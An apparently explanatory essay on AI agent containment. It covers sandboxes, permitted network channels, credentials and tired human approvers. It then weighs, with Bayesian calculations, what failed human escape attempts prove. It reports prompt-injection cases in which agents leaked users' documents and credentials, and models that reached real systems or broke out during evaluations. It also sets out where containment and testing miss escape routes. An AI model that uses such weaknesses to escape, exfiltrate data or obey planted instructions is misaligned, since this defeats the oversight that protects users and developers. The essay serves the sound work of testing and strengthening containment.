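# What failed human escape attempts show about the strength of AI containment, compared with formal security analysis

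## Two ways of judging whether a containment holds

In AI safety, containment means the technical and human barriers developers use to keep an AI system from reaching anything outside a permitted environment. Most of these systems are agents, which are language models that run commands, open files, call other software and work for long stretches without a person directing each step. Developers contain agents during training and testing and, more loosely, once customers use them.

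There are two main ways to judge whether the barriers will hold. One is to ask somebody skilled to try to get out. The other is to analyse the design by writing down who the attacker is and what the barriers must stop, then reasoning about whether any route out remains, sometimes with a machine-checked proof.

### What a containment consists of

The core of a containment is usually an isolated machine, such as a container (a walled-off compartment of a shared operating system) or a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). This kind of isolation is called sandboxing. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) defines it for agents as explicit limits on each component: a restricted view of the files, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone grants them. The paper adds that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through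 the controls.

A useful agent needs some contact with the outside, at least a connection to the servers that run the model, so developers permit certain network channels and block the rest. But a permitted channel can carry more than its designers intended. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that followed instructions hidden in a file and sent a user's documents to an attacker's account. The sandbox worked as designed, but the documents left through a destination that had to be allowed because the product could not run without it. Anthropic's engineers now treat approving a destination as permitting everything an agent can do there.

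Credentials, meaning passwords and access keys, are a separate barrier. If a key never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it. Another barrier is configuration, the settings that determine which of the intended barriers are switched on. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests because an outside evaluator's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on that one layer where it needed several. It now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

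The people who approve requests, watch alerts and stop runs are also part of the containment, and they get tired. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, according to the company's usage data, and the company says they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares the year's agent incidents at three companies and concludes that assurance should cover the complete system, including tools, identities, shared services, networks, monitors, human authority and outside partners as well as the sandbox. There is little agreement on how to grade such a system. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026), the chief executive of the software company Coder looked for a standard for scoring even a single sandbox and found only one, a taxonomy from March 2026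 that is still under review. It splits a sandbox into seven layers, from the isolation of the machine up to audit logs, and rates each layer's strength from 0 (no enforcement) to 4. Rules that the contained program can ignore score 1.

Developers rely on containment because the alternatives only influence what a model tends to do, so they sometimes fail. Anthropic reports that attackers who plant malicious instructions in the content an agent reads succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into launching Claude with a harmful prompt, and the model sent out the target credentials in 24 of 25 repeats. The request seemed to come from the legitimate user, so there was nothing unusual for the model-level defences to detect. Only limits on file access and network traffic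 would have stopped the credentials from being sent out.

Security testing removes even the partial protection, because developers switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure its full capabilities, as OpenAI had done in the evaluations from which its models broke out in 2026. Preventing an escape then depends almost entirely on the containment.

### Putting a person in the AI's place

An escape attempt is a deliberate effort to reach, from inside a containment, something its rules forbid. The attempt can be made by an AI, and Anthropic has pre-release models attack the company's own virtual machines. The older method is to use people. CSO Magazine (2003) traces it to the 1970s, when members of the US military formed "tiger teams" to try to break into sensitive computers run by other military groups. This practice led to the civilian penetration test, in which a company hires specialists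 to attack its systems and report what they find.

*Penetration Testing* (Lui, 2007) notes that a test can simulate an insider as well as an outside attacker, and that the sponsor can vary how much the tester knows about the target. In the AI version, a security researcher starts inside with the agent's access and tries to get out or to act without the monitors noticing. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI agents, placed one researcher inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the company's agent monitoring and security systems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the researcher's brief was to imagine being an evil Claude. The exercise revealed several new weaknesses.

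What such an exercise can show depends on choices that its organisers make before it starts.

- **Starting access.** The tester should hold what the agent would hold: the same command line, files, tools and keys. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), which puts AI models through a similar test, starts each model with a command line inside a container.
- **Knowledge.** A tester may get the design documents and source code, or nothing. An agent that spends its days in a company's code could know a great deal about the barriers, so a tester with less information makes for a weaker test than the real threat.
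- **Time.** Three weeks is long for a commercial test and short next to the working life of an agent that runs around the clock.
- **Rules.** Testers work under rules of engagement, which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, describes as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties settle before a test begins. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends recording whether the attacker is an insider or an outsider, which tools are available, and how much social engineering (deceiving staff) the rules allow. When the tester is itself an AI, Anthropic's guidance to its partners is stricter: the model must stop and report if it gets out, under close human supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
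- **What counts as getting out.** The container benchmark has a clean answer. A secret string, or flag, sits in an outer layer, and a model that retrieves it has escaped.

Real containments rarely allow such a clear test. Suppose the tester reaches a forbidden server and an alert goes off a minute later. The sandbox has failed, but the containment may have held if it includes the people who answer alerts. It can be just as unclear whether a containment has held when data leaves through a permitted channel. The organisers have to decide how to judge these cases before the test, because a sponsor who decides afterwards has an incentive to be lenient.

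A campaign is the whole effort of one tester or team. It counts as a single trial because each step depends on the last. A tester who commits to a mistaken idea on the second day of a two-week campaign may spend the remaining days working from it, so the fourteen days are not fourteen independent attempts. A campaign that ends without an escape gives a null result.

### What "failed" can mean

A null result is compatible with at least four states of affairs.

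- **No route existed.** The containment was sound, at least against an attacker with this starting access. Sponsors naturally hope for this reading.
- **A route existed and the tester did not find it.** The flaw may have lain outside the tester's experience, or in a component that looked too dull to examine.
- **Time ran out.** The tester had a promising lead, or two barriers down out of three, when the contract ended. Michel (2017), in *The Validity of Penetration Tests*, writing as a professional tester, reports that deadlines do limit how far testers get, and advises readers to ask how many hours went into the actual test.
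- **The rules forbade the route.** Michel describes an extreme case in which testers received two network addresses as the measure of an entire cloud infrastructure. In a test of AI containment, the forbidden routes might include deceiving employees or touching a supplier's systems. An agent that is trying to escape has no contract to honour.

Good records help with some of this. The scope document shows what the rules excluded, and a log of unfinished leads shows whether lack of time stopped the tester. But no log can distinguish a sound containment from one with an undiscovered flaw, because the tester records the same dead ends in both cases. Raftari similarly argues that a clean result from a review of past activity is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that the records were complete and that the search would have detected the activity it targeted.

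Michel warns that companies often choose and pay their own auditors, and that when a regulator or insurer requires testing, its scope tends to be as narrow as possible. METR has been open about the limits of its access. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider assessment of four AI companies, each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information. There is no sign that any company did so to hide a bad result, but when companies can withdraw silently, published results may be better than the average result.

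A null result also becomes less reliable over time. According to British government guidance reproduced by Cybertzar, a well-scoped penetration test can show only that the tested components follow good practice and have no common or publicly known vulnerabilities "at the time of the test". Afterwards, someone may change a setting or the attacker may improve. The attacker's improvement is an acute problem for AI. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calls an exclusive focus on securing test environments a "losing battle" because the agents inside will be much more capable in six months.

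### What analysts do instead

Analysis starts from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can do and what the system must protect. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), a recent design for AI agents, puts the agent in one protected virtual machine and the software that polices it in another. Its threat model assumes that the attacker fully controls the agent's machine and may have help from the host computer underneath. The design has to trust components including the hardware, the firmware and the policing software, and the threat model excludes threats such as physical attacks and the misuse of remote services that the agent may legitimately contact. The guarantees hold only within those limits. The exclusion of remote-service misuse seems to cover the leak through an approved destination that Anthropic described, so a user of *Airlock* would need some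 other defence against it.

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that would achieve it. The goal, such as "copy a file to the outside", sits at the top. The branches below show alternatives, any one of which is enough, and joint steps, all of which the attacker needs. People drawing the tree have to consider combinations. Raftari argues that reviewing each control separately misses these combinations, because controls that look acceptable individually can together open a path out.

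The most rigorous form of analysis is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The proof covers every case within the specification, including those that no human tester would have thought to try. It covers nothing outside the specification, so the choice of which component to verify matters a good deal. In Anthropic's experience, the mature, widely used isolation software was dependable, and the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself.

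Developers can combine this material in a safety argument, or safety case, which is a structured case that a system is acceptably safe. It links a top claim, such as "the agent cannot reach the internet", to sub-claims and the evidence for each. A failed escape attempt can be one piece of that evidence.

### The asymmetry

One successful escape shows that a containment has a way out, but showing that it has none would require ruling out every possible route, and nobody has a full list of those. In *Penetration Testing* (2002), Geer and Harthorne make this point in terms of the philosophy of science. They conclude that penetration testing is at best a science of insecurity, because a test can refute the hypothesis that a system is secure, but refuting the hypothesis that it is insecure would take a complete list of its possible flaws.

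In the 2007 article *About Penetration Testing*, the computer security researcher Matt Bishop wrote that neither testers nor their sponsors should claim that a test has found every flaw, or that a failure to find flaws means the system is secure. Testers can say at most that the flaws they looked for and did not find are absent, which gives "some idea" of how secure the design and implementation are overall. Even this may be slightly generous, since testers commonly miss flaws they are looking for, so the claim depends on how good the search was. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, made the same complaint after the AI incidents of July 2026, telling SecureWorld that what had passed for verification was "tests coming back clean".

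A null result still has value, because the asymmetry concerns proof and most decisions about containment rest on something less. Three weeks of competent but unsuccessful effort should raise confidence somewhat, while an idle afternoon should raise it hardly at all. Bishop's "some idea" does not specify how large that difference is. The remaining questions are how much a null result should change belief in the containment and what analysis can supply that the attempt cannot.

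## How far a failed attempt should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, determines how much a failed escape campaign should change belief, provided two numbers are available. The first is the prior, the probability before the campaign that the containment has an escape route. The second is the campaign's detection power, the probability that it would have succeeded if a route existed.

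In *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, Bertolino and Strigini (1996) address the same problem in software testing. To judge whether a long run of passed tests reflects a sound program or weak tests, they estimate the tests' detection power, meaning the probability that the tests would expose a fault if the program had one.

### One campaign, then five

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that a route exists and that none does, so the prior is 50%. A team with a detection power of 60% runs a campaign and fails to get out. (The 60% is a round number for illustration. Real values have to come from studies of what testers find.) Two different histories could have led to this result:

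- A route exists and the team missed it. The probability is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
- No route exists, so the team was bound to fail. The probability is 0.5 × 1 = 0.50.

Given the failure, the probability that a route exists is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.50) = 28.6%, where 0.20 is the probability that a route exists and the team misses it, and 0.50 is the probability that no route exists. So one failed campaign by a fairly good team lowers the developer's estimate that a route exists from 50% to about 29%.

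The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability if the containment is weak divided by its probability if the containment is strong, which here is 0.4 / 1 = 0.4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or 28.6% as before. If several teams try separately and their chances of missing a route are independent, their ratios multiply. Five failures give a combined ratio of 0.4⁵ = 0.0102, which lowers the probability that a route exists to about 1%.

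Detection power largely determines how far a failed campaign lowers the developer's estimate. With a power of 10%, one failed campaign lowers it only from 50% to 47.4%, and five lower it to 37.1%. With a power of 90%, a single failure lowers it to 9.1%.

Bertolino and Strigini's analysis suggests that sponsors will tend to overestimate power, because a test exposes a fault only if it triggers the fault and a person or program then recognises that the output is wrong. In a containment test, recognition would fail if a tester moved data out through a permitted channel and the organisers didn't count it as an escape. If the tester would reach a route 75% of the time and the organisers would recognise the result 80% of the time, the power is only 60%.

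Testers' power to find escape routes also declines as developers fix the ones already found. Debugging removes the easily found faults first, so the remaining ones are harder to find with the same methods. A team that found three routes in earlier rounds and none in the fourth is probably less able to find any that remain, so relying on its earlier record would overstate how much evidence the fourth result gives that the containment is strong.

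### When every team misses the same flaws

The fall to 1% depends on the five teams missing flaws independently. Testers who trained on the same material and use the same tools may well all miss the same class of flaws, however many of them a developer hires.

Suppose that if a route exists, there is a 20% chance that it lies in the shared blind spot. Keep each team's overall detection power at 60%, so that a single team looks exactly as good as before. Since all of that power now has to come from the 80% of flaws that are visible, a team must find a visible flaw with probability 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, and miss it 25% of the time. The probability that k teams all fail when a route exists is then

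0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ᵏ

If a route exists, the probability that one team fails is still 0.4. The probability that all five teams fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00098 = 0.2008, about twenty times the earlier figure of 0.0102. From a 50% prior, five failures lower the probability that a route exists to 0.2008 / 1.2008 = 16.7%.

| Failed campaigns | Route exists, if teams miss independently | Route exists, with a 20% shared blind spot |
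| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 16.7% |

This is the unknown-unknowns problem in formal terms. Let π be the prior probability that an escape route exists, and b the share of possible flaws that lie in the blind spot, where no team of this kind could find them. As failed campaigns accumulate, the probability that a route exists falls toward a lower limit of πb / (πb + 1 − π). This limit doesn't depend on the number of teams or their skill at finding visible flaws. After five failures, more than 99% of the remaining probability comes from flaws in the blind spot, so hiring a sixth team would be close to a waste of money. If a different method could catch just half of the flaws in the blind spot and found none, the probability that a route exists would fall from 16.7% to about 9%.

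(The model assumes at most one route. A containment with several separate flaws is more likely to have at least one that the teams can see, so a clean result argues more strongly against a badly flawed containment than against one with a single obscure hole.)

Failed attempts are also weaker evidence when some flaws are merely harder to find than others, without any absolute blind spot. Suppose each team would find half of all possible flaws 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Average power is still 60%, but five failures leave a 7.8% chance of a route, instead of the 1% they would leave if every flaw had the same 60% chance of being found. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write to one specification. When one version fails on an input, the input is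 probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail on it too, even if the teams never communicate. In experiments, such programs were more reliable than single versions, but the gain was much smaller than it would have been if their failures were independent.

The search for Air France Flight 447 is a well-documented case of a shared blind spot from outside computing. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days without hearing anything. French accident investigators later asked a team of search analysts where the wreck was most likely to lie. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the analysts applied Bayes' rule to every patch of seabed. For each patch, they multiplied the probability that the wreck lay there by the chance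 that the search would have missed it, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

The analysts therefore had to decide how much weight to give the silence as evidence. Based on earlier accidents, they put each beacon's chance of surviving the crash at 80%. They put the sensors' chance of detecting a working beacon within range at 90%. The ships would have heard at least one beacon with probability 0.92 if the two survived or failed independently, and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The analysts gave the second case a weight of three quarters, which produced an overall probability of 0.77.

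The wreck turned up in April 2011 inside the area the ships had covered. A recovered beacon gave no signal when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery, and Stone and colleagues concluded that both beacons had probably failed. More ships would not have helped, but switching to sonar that could detect wreckage directly did, as did an alternative map that assumed dead beacons and gave the wreck's actual position a high probability. A 2014 comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observes that searchers who had treated the area as cleared would never have found the aircraft.

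Elsewhere, the analysts had explicitly allowed for their own ignorance. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before finding any debris, which seemed implausibly long. So the analysts gave a probability of 0.7 to the search having been ineffective "for reasons unknown to us", and only 0.3 to their detailed model of it. Like the 0.2 in the blind-spot formula, this allowance keeps a failed search from counting for more than the searchers' understanding of it can justify.

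### Telling a weak containment from a strong one

The probability that an attempt fails against a strong containment is 1 if "strong" means that no escape route exists. Developers often use the word more loosely, for instance to mean that escape would take months of expert work. A good team might then occasionally escape from a containment that its owner considers acceptable.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out the general version. The July 2026 paper is about testers who try to draw harmful output from AI models, but the algebra carries over to escape attempts. It uses two elicitation rates: q₁ is the probability that the procedure succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the system is acceptable. A null result from n independent trials has a likelihood ratio of

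[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur expresses the weight of evidence in bits, where each bit of reassurance halves the odds that the system is unsafe. The rates below are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements of any real team. The last column converts the bits into a probability, starting from a 50% prior.

| Failed campaigns | Success rate if weak (q₁) | Success rate if acceptable (q₀) | Evidence | Chance the system is weak |
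| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits | 0.002% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 11.6% |

One failed campaign that distinguishes well between weak and acceptable systems gives slightly more evidence than five that do not, even though the testers in every row would beat a weak system nine times out of ten. A team's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how informative its failures are. If the team breaks nearly every system, a failure could just mean it had a bad week. Failures also become less informative when organisers define an escape too loosely. If a tester can score by touching a forbidden server for a second before an alert ends the run, success rates rise against both weak and acceptable systems, and the gap between them closes.

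Kaur's comparison is encouraging about testing by skilled people. A fixed list of test prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match the single discriminating campaign, if the prompts draw out harm once in a thousand tries from an unsafe model and half as often from an acceptable one. But this only holds if evaluators count each campaign as one trial, however many probes it contains. For a second trial, somebody else has to start from the beginning with no shared information. Kaur thinks the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour is to count the probes separately.

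Separate campaigns can also be less independent than they look. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. If five testers from each of four firms run one campaign each, and the correlation within each firm is 0.3, the twenty campaigns provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Kaur treats this correction as a first approximation, and it would not capture a blind spot that all four firms share.

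The strength of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Under Kaur's decision rule, someone who considers deploying an unsafe system 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower to deploy. If independent teams each have a 60% chance of escaping a weak containment and no chance of escaping a strong one, five failures give a ratio of 0.0102, just above the threshold, and a sixth brings it below. With the 20% shared blind spot, the ratio never falls below 0.2, so no number of failed campaigns would be enough for this person.

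### Positive controls

To weigh a null result, we need to know how often the testers succeed when escape is possible. The direct way to measure this is a positive control, in which the organisers give the same testers a containment with a known flaw and keep the access, time and rules the same. The fraction of campaigns that escape from it estimates detection power. Kaur's version for AI models is a reference model that certainly has the capability being tested for. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their testing procedure succeeds against them, so readers cannot weigh their null results.

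A small control gives only a rough estimate of power. If three out of five teams escape from the flawed containment, the best estimate of power is 60%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 14.7% to 94.7%. One failure against the real containment would lower a 50% prior that it is flawed to 46% if power is at the bottom of that range, and to 5% if power is at the top. The sponsor still learns that the team has some ability to escape, since even the bottom of the range is well above zero. If 20 out of 20 campaigns escaped from the control, power would be at least 86.1% with 95% confidence, but very few sponsors could pay for that many campaigns.

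The control also has to resemble the real test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a quantity that depends on the threat model, the conditions of the attack and the judge who decides what counts as success. Changing any of these changes what the rate measures. A control that gave testers three weeks with the source code would be weak evidence of power in a three-day test without it. Testers who know that they have the flawed copy will probably also search for longer, so the organisers should not tell them which copy they have. Kaur raises a related worry that AI models may behave differently when they detect an evaluation, so that the measured rate overstates the procedure's power against the real target.

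Choosing which flaw to plant is a harder problem. Bertolino and Strigini discuss seeding programs with simple artificial faults to see how many the tests catch. They consider this reasonable for small procedures but untrustworthy for complex software, where many failures come from subtle mismatches between components that are hard to imitate realistically. Faults can also mask each other, so planting them one at a time may give the wrong answer. Most containments for AI agents are complex, so it would be better to plant flaws that testers elsewhere missed and someone later discovered by accident than to plant textbook errors.

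Organisers can't plant a flaw they haven't thought of, so planted flaws can't fully measure a blind spot that the organisers share. In the Air France search, the sonar crews detected oil drums and other small objects on the seabed, which Stone and colleagues took as confirmation that the sonar was working. They had no such check on the beacons, only the survival rates of beacons in other crashes, and the beacons misled the search.

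### The chance of escape per attempt

An escape route can exist even when any given attempt is unlikely to succeed, and this matters more when an attacker can keep trying. Many AI evaluations report an escape rate over repeated attempts, which is closer to a measure of how likely an attempt is to succeed than of whether a route exists.

Suppose 20 independent campaigns have all failed, and each had the same unknown probability p of success. The probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%. If p were higher, the chance of at least one success would exceed 95%. The escape rate is therefore at most 13.9%, at 95% confidence.

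Medical researchers use a shortcut for this, the rule of three. If no harmful event occurs among n patients, the upper 95% limit on its probability is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 20 campaigns the shortcut gives 15%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30, so the exact formula is better here. The paper also advises checking how thorough the detection methods were before relying on a count of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that never appeared in trials.

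Miscounting trials can make the formula's bound far too low. For a single failed campaign, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 95%, which is nearly useless. An organiser who counted a hundred probes inside that campaign as a hundred trials would report a bound of about 3%.

Even a valid bound of 13.9% gives little assurance against an attacker who keeps trying. If the true success rate were one in a thousand, twenty campaigns would all fail 98% of the time. But an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would escape with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%. To show with 95% confidence that 1,000 attempts carry a total risk below 1%, a developer would need about 300,000 failed campaigns.

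Engineers met this problem decades ago with aircraft software, which is commonly required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability and sees it run for some period without failing. If failures come at a constant but unknown rate, the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free period t₀ is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has only an even chance of surviving as long again. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion hours without failure. On the same assumptions, a containment that had withstood three weeks of attack would have an even chance of withstanding the next three and about one chance in eleven of withstanding the next thirty.

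In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long direct testing would take. For a system with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, the expected wait for a single failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years. The one exception they found is a system that receives only one input a month in service. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, an equivalent test takes 16 days. AI containment is closer to the reverse case, in which testing is slower than service, because a human campaign takes days or weeks while software can launch attempts continuously and in parallel.

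Most developers claim far less reliability for a containment than one failure in a billion hours. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said that what testing can support depends on the system and the evidence, and they objected to readers who had wrongly credited them with setting a universal limit. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical, which made other doubts more prominent, such as whether the test equipment and the judge of the results could be trusted.

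One way around the problem of repeated attempts is to argue that no flaw exists. With any non-zero failure rate, the probability of at least one failure approaches 1 as attempts accumulate, but a fault-free program never fails. Bertolino and Strigini consider a program that must run for ten years at 20 invocations a second. A 99% probability that the program contains no fault is enough for a 99% chance that it never fails. Supporting the same chance with a failure rate would require a rate below one in 100 billion per invocation.

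The same applies to escapes. In the blind-spot example, the chance that a route exists is 16.7%, so the chance that anyone ever escapes by one is at most 16.7%, however many times they try, as long as the containment and the attacker's starting access stay the same. For a persistent attacker, this limit is more useful than the 13.9% per attempt. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* combines both kinds of claim in one Bayesian calculation, and conservative versions of that approach exist for assessors who distrust their own priors.

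### Very many rare flaws

The calculations so far assume that the tester and the attacker are looking for the same hole, which may not be true in a large system. Ross Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. The attacker has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year, while the defender has the source code, a large staff and 10 million hours a year.

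With a million bugs at those rates, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average, so the attacker finds one bug in the first year. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000 bugs, with only a 10% chance that the attacker's is among them. His inputs actually imply about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. This correction strengthens his argument, because the defender almost certainly misses the attacker's bug despite doing ten thousand times as much work.

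A 1,000-hour campaign has a 63% chance of finding some flaw in Anderson's product, which has a million of them, so finding none would be decent evidence that the product has fewer. Against a system with only a thousand such flaws, the same campaign would find one about 0.1% of the time, and its failure would mean practically nothing. It therefore takes much less testing to rule out a containment full of holes than to learn much about whether it has a few obscure ones, which may be all that a large number of attackers needs.

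Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then the attacker needs only a hundred helpers, which still takes far less effort than the defender's search. Perhaps one fix removes a whole class of bugs, as a new compiler might do for a common memory error. Or the designers can make the security-critical part small enough for people to find every bug in it. The last two change the system instead of adding hours of search, and they suit containment better than the operating system Anderson had in mind. An isolation layer can be much smaller than the software it isolates. How far this helps depends on how many tools, network services and human approvals the containment also relies on.

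### If the inputs are guesses

An obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the prior or the detection power, so the precise-looking answers are guesses passed through a formula. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some practitioners they respect hold a version of this view about software reliability. Those practitioners think that demanding probabilities for design faults wastes resources and tempts people into self-delusion.

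The complaint is partly right. Changing the prior changes the answer a great deal:

| Prior chance of a route | After one failed campaign | After five, independent | After five, 20% shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 1.0% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 78.3% | 8.4% | 64.4% |

But the likelihood ratio is the same in every row of a column (0.4, 0.0102 and 0.2008, in column order). It measures only the evidence from the campaign, so a developer can publish it without defending any prior. A regulator who starts at 90% and an engineer who starts at 10% will still disagree about the containment afterwards, but they can both use the ratio and agree on how far the test should have moved them.

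Detection power is easier to estimate than the prior. A positive control gives a range, and a cautious developer can use the lower end. Kaur recommends the same approach for the success rate against acceptable systems, where using an upper bound gives a conservative estimate of how well the campaign discriminates. Stone and colleagues similarly capped their sensors' detection probability at 0.9, because they knew from past searches that estimates based on manufacturers' specifications and operators' opinions tend to be optimistic.

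People who refuse to give numbers are still guessing. Someone who approves a containment after two clean campaigns has judged how good the testers were at finding flaws and how likely a flaw was in the first place, and nobody can check those judgements unless they are stated. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the critics along these lines. They count it as a benefit of the probabilistic method that it can show, before a system is deployed, that there are only limited grounds for confidence in it.

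The complaint is stronger when applied to the size of the shared blind spot. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an escape route exists, and each team has a 60% chance of finding one if it does. If the blind spot covers 5% of possible flaws, five failures lower the chance that a route exists to 5.3%. If it covers 20%, they lower it to 16.7%. If it covers 40%, they lower it only to 28.6%, the same as after one failure, because each team already finds every visible flaw and the other four add nothing. A single team's success rate is 60% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart, and a control with a planted flaw helps only if the flaw comes from the blind spot.

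Track records would help test whether the teams' misses are independent. Suppose 60 containments each started with an even chance of having a flaw, and each withstood five teams. Fewer than one of the 60 should later turn out to have an escape route if the misses were independent, compared with about ten if there were a 20% blind spot. The count would be a minimum, because it would leave out flaws that nobody ever discovers, but even four or five would be enough to reject the assumption of independence.

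## What human testers find and what they leave behind

The calculations so far used invented values, such as a detection power of 60% and a blind spot of 20%. There seem to be no published measurements of either for people trying to escape AI containment. The closest substitutes are experiments on penetration testers and code reviewers, and records of software flaws that several people reported independently. This evidence suggests that one skilled tester finds a small share of the flaws in a large system, and that two testers find mostly different ones. It is less clear how far this applies to a small, hardened containment.

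### Ten professionals on one network

For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack the live computer science networks of a large university. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and the university required monthly scans for known flaws. Nobody had planted flaws for the testers to find. Each tester had a student-level account and four days of access, and was asked to work at least ten hours. The researchers also ran several AI agents on the same networks, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one language model directs others.

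Together, the ten testers found 49 distinct valid flaws. Each tester found between 3 and 13. The full list of findings has 69 valid human entries, including duplicates, so the average tester found about seven flaws, or 14% of the 49. Yet every tester found at least one critical flaw that gave them system-level or administrator-level access.

All ten testers found a serious way in, which puts the chance that a tester will find one at 74% or more with 95% confidence. A tester who found nothing in this network would therefore have given strong evidence that it had improved. The chance that a tester will find a particular flaw is much lower. It averages 14% across the 49 flaws found, and even that is too high because it leaves out the flaws that all ten missed. If a system has a 50% chance of containing a single flaw, about as hard to find as a typical one of the 49, one failed campaign lowers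 that chance only to 46%.

The testers found mostly different flaws. Eight of the ten found a way to take remote control of certain Windows machines, and six found a flaw in a server-management console. These two flaws account for 14 of the 69 entries. That leaves 55 for the other 47 flaws, so at least 39 of the 49 flaws were found by only one tester. On average, two testers had little more than one flaw in common.

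This matters to a sponsor deciding whether to pay for more testers or better ones. The two testers with the highest totals found 13 flaws each, so together they found at most 26 of the 49. The other eight found at least 23 that these two missed. Five testers picked at random from the ten would have found about 28 flaws, and the other five would have added about 21. Eric Rescorla's earlier paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument that testing a large system quickly reaches diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. Ten short tests did not come close to that point on this network.

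Skill made more difference to which flaws people found. Lin and colleagues rated each flaw from 1 to 10 for how hard it was to detect, where 2 means that an ordinary scanning tool would pick it up. Of the 69 entries, 42 scored 1 or 2. Only 12 scored 4 or higher, meaning at least nontrivial manual work or specialised public tools, and one tester made six of those. Three other testers made the remaining six, and six testers made none at all. The other tester with 13 finds was in this last group, with ten of the 13 at scanner level. (The tester with six hard finds had also done a lot of outside reconnaissance before the clock started.)

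If a containment's owners have already run the scanners, as they should have, only the harder flaws are left. On this evidence, most of the ten professionals would then have had nothing to report, and hiring more people like them would have added little. The exceptions are hard to identify in advance. The four testers who rated their own hacking skill at 8 out of 10 averaged 9.75 valid findings, against 5 for the other six. But one of those four, who runs a penetration-testing firm and has found critical flaws in software with at least half a million users, found only five flaws here. Time spent actively typing did not correlate with success.

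The experiment also produced a small example of a shared blind spot. One server-management console was so old that modern browsers refused to load its login page. The human testers gave up on it and none found its flaw. More testers with the same browsers would probably have missed it too. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in within hours, because they worked from the command line and didn't need the page to load. But ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly, and it had trouble with the Windows machines that eight people broke into.

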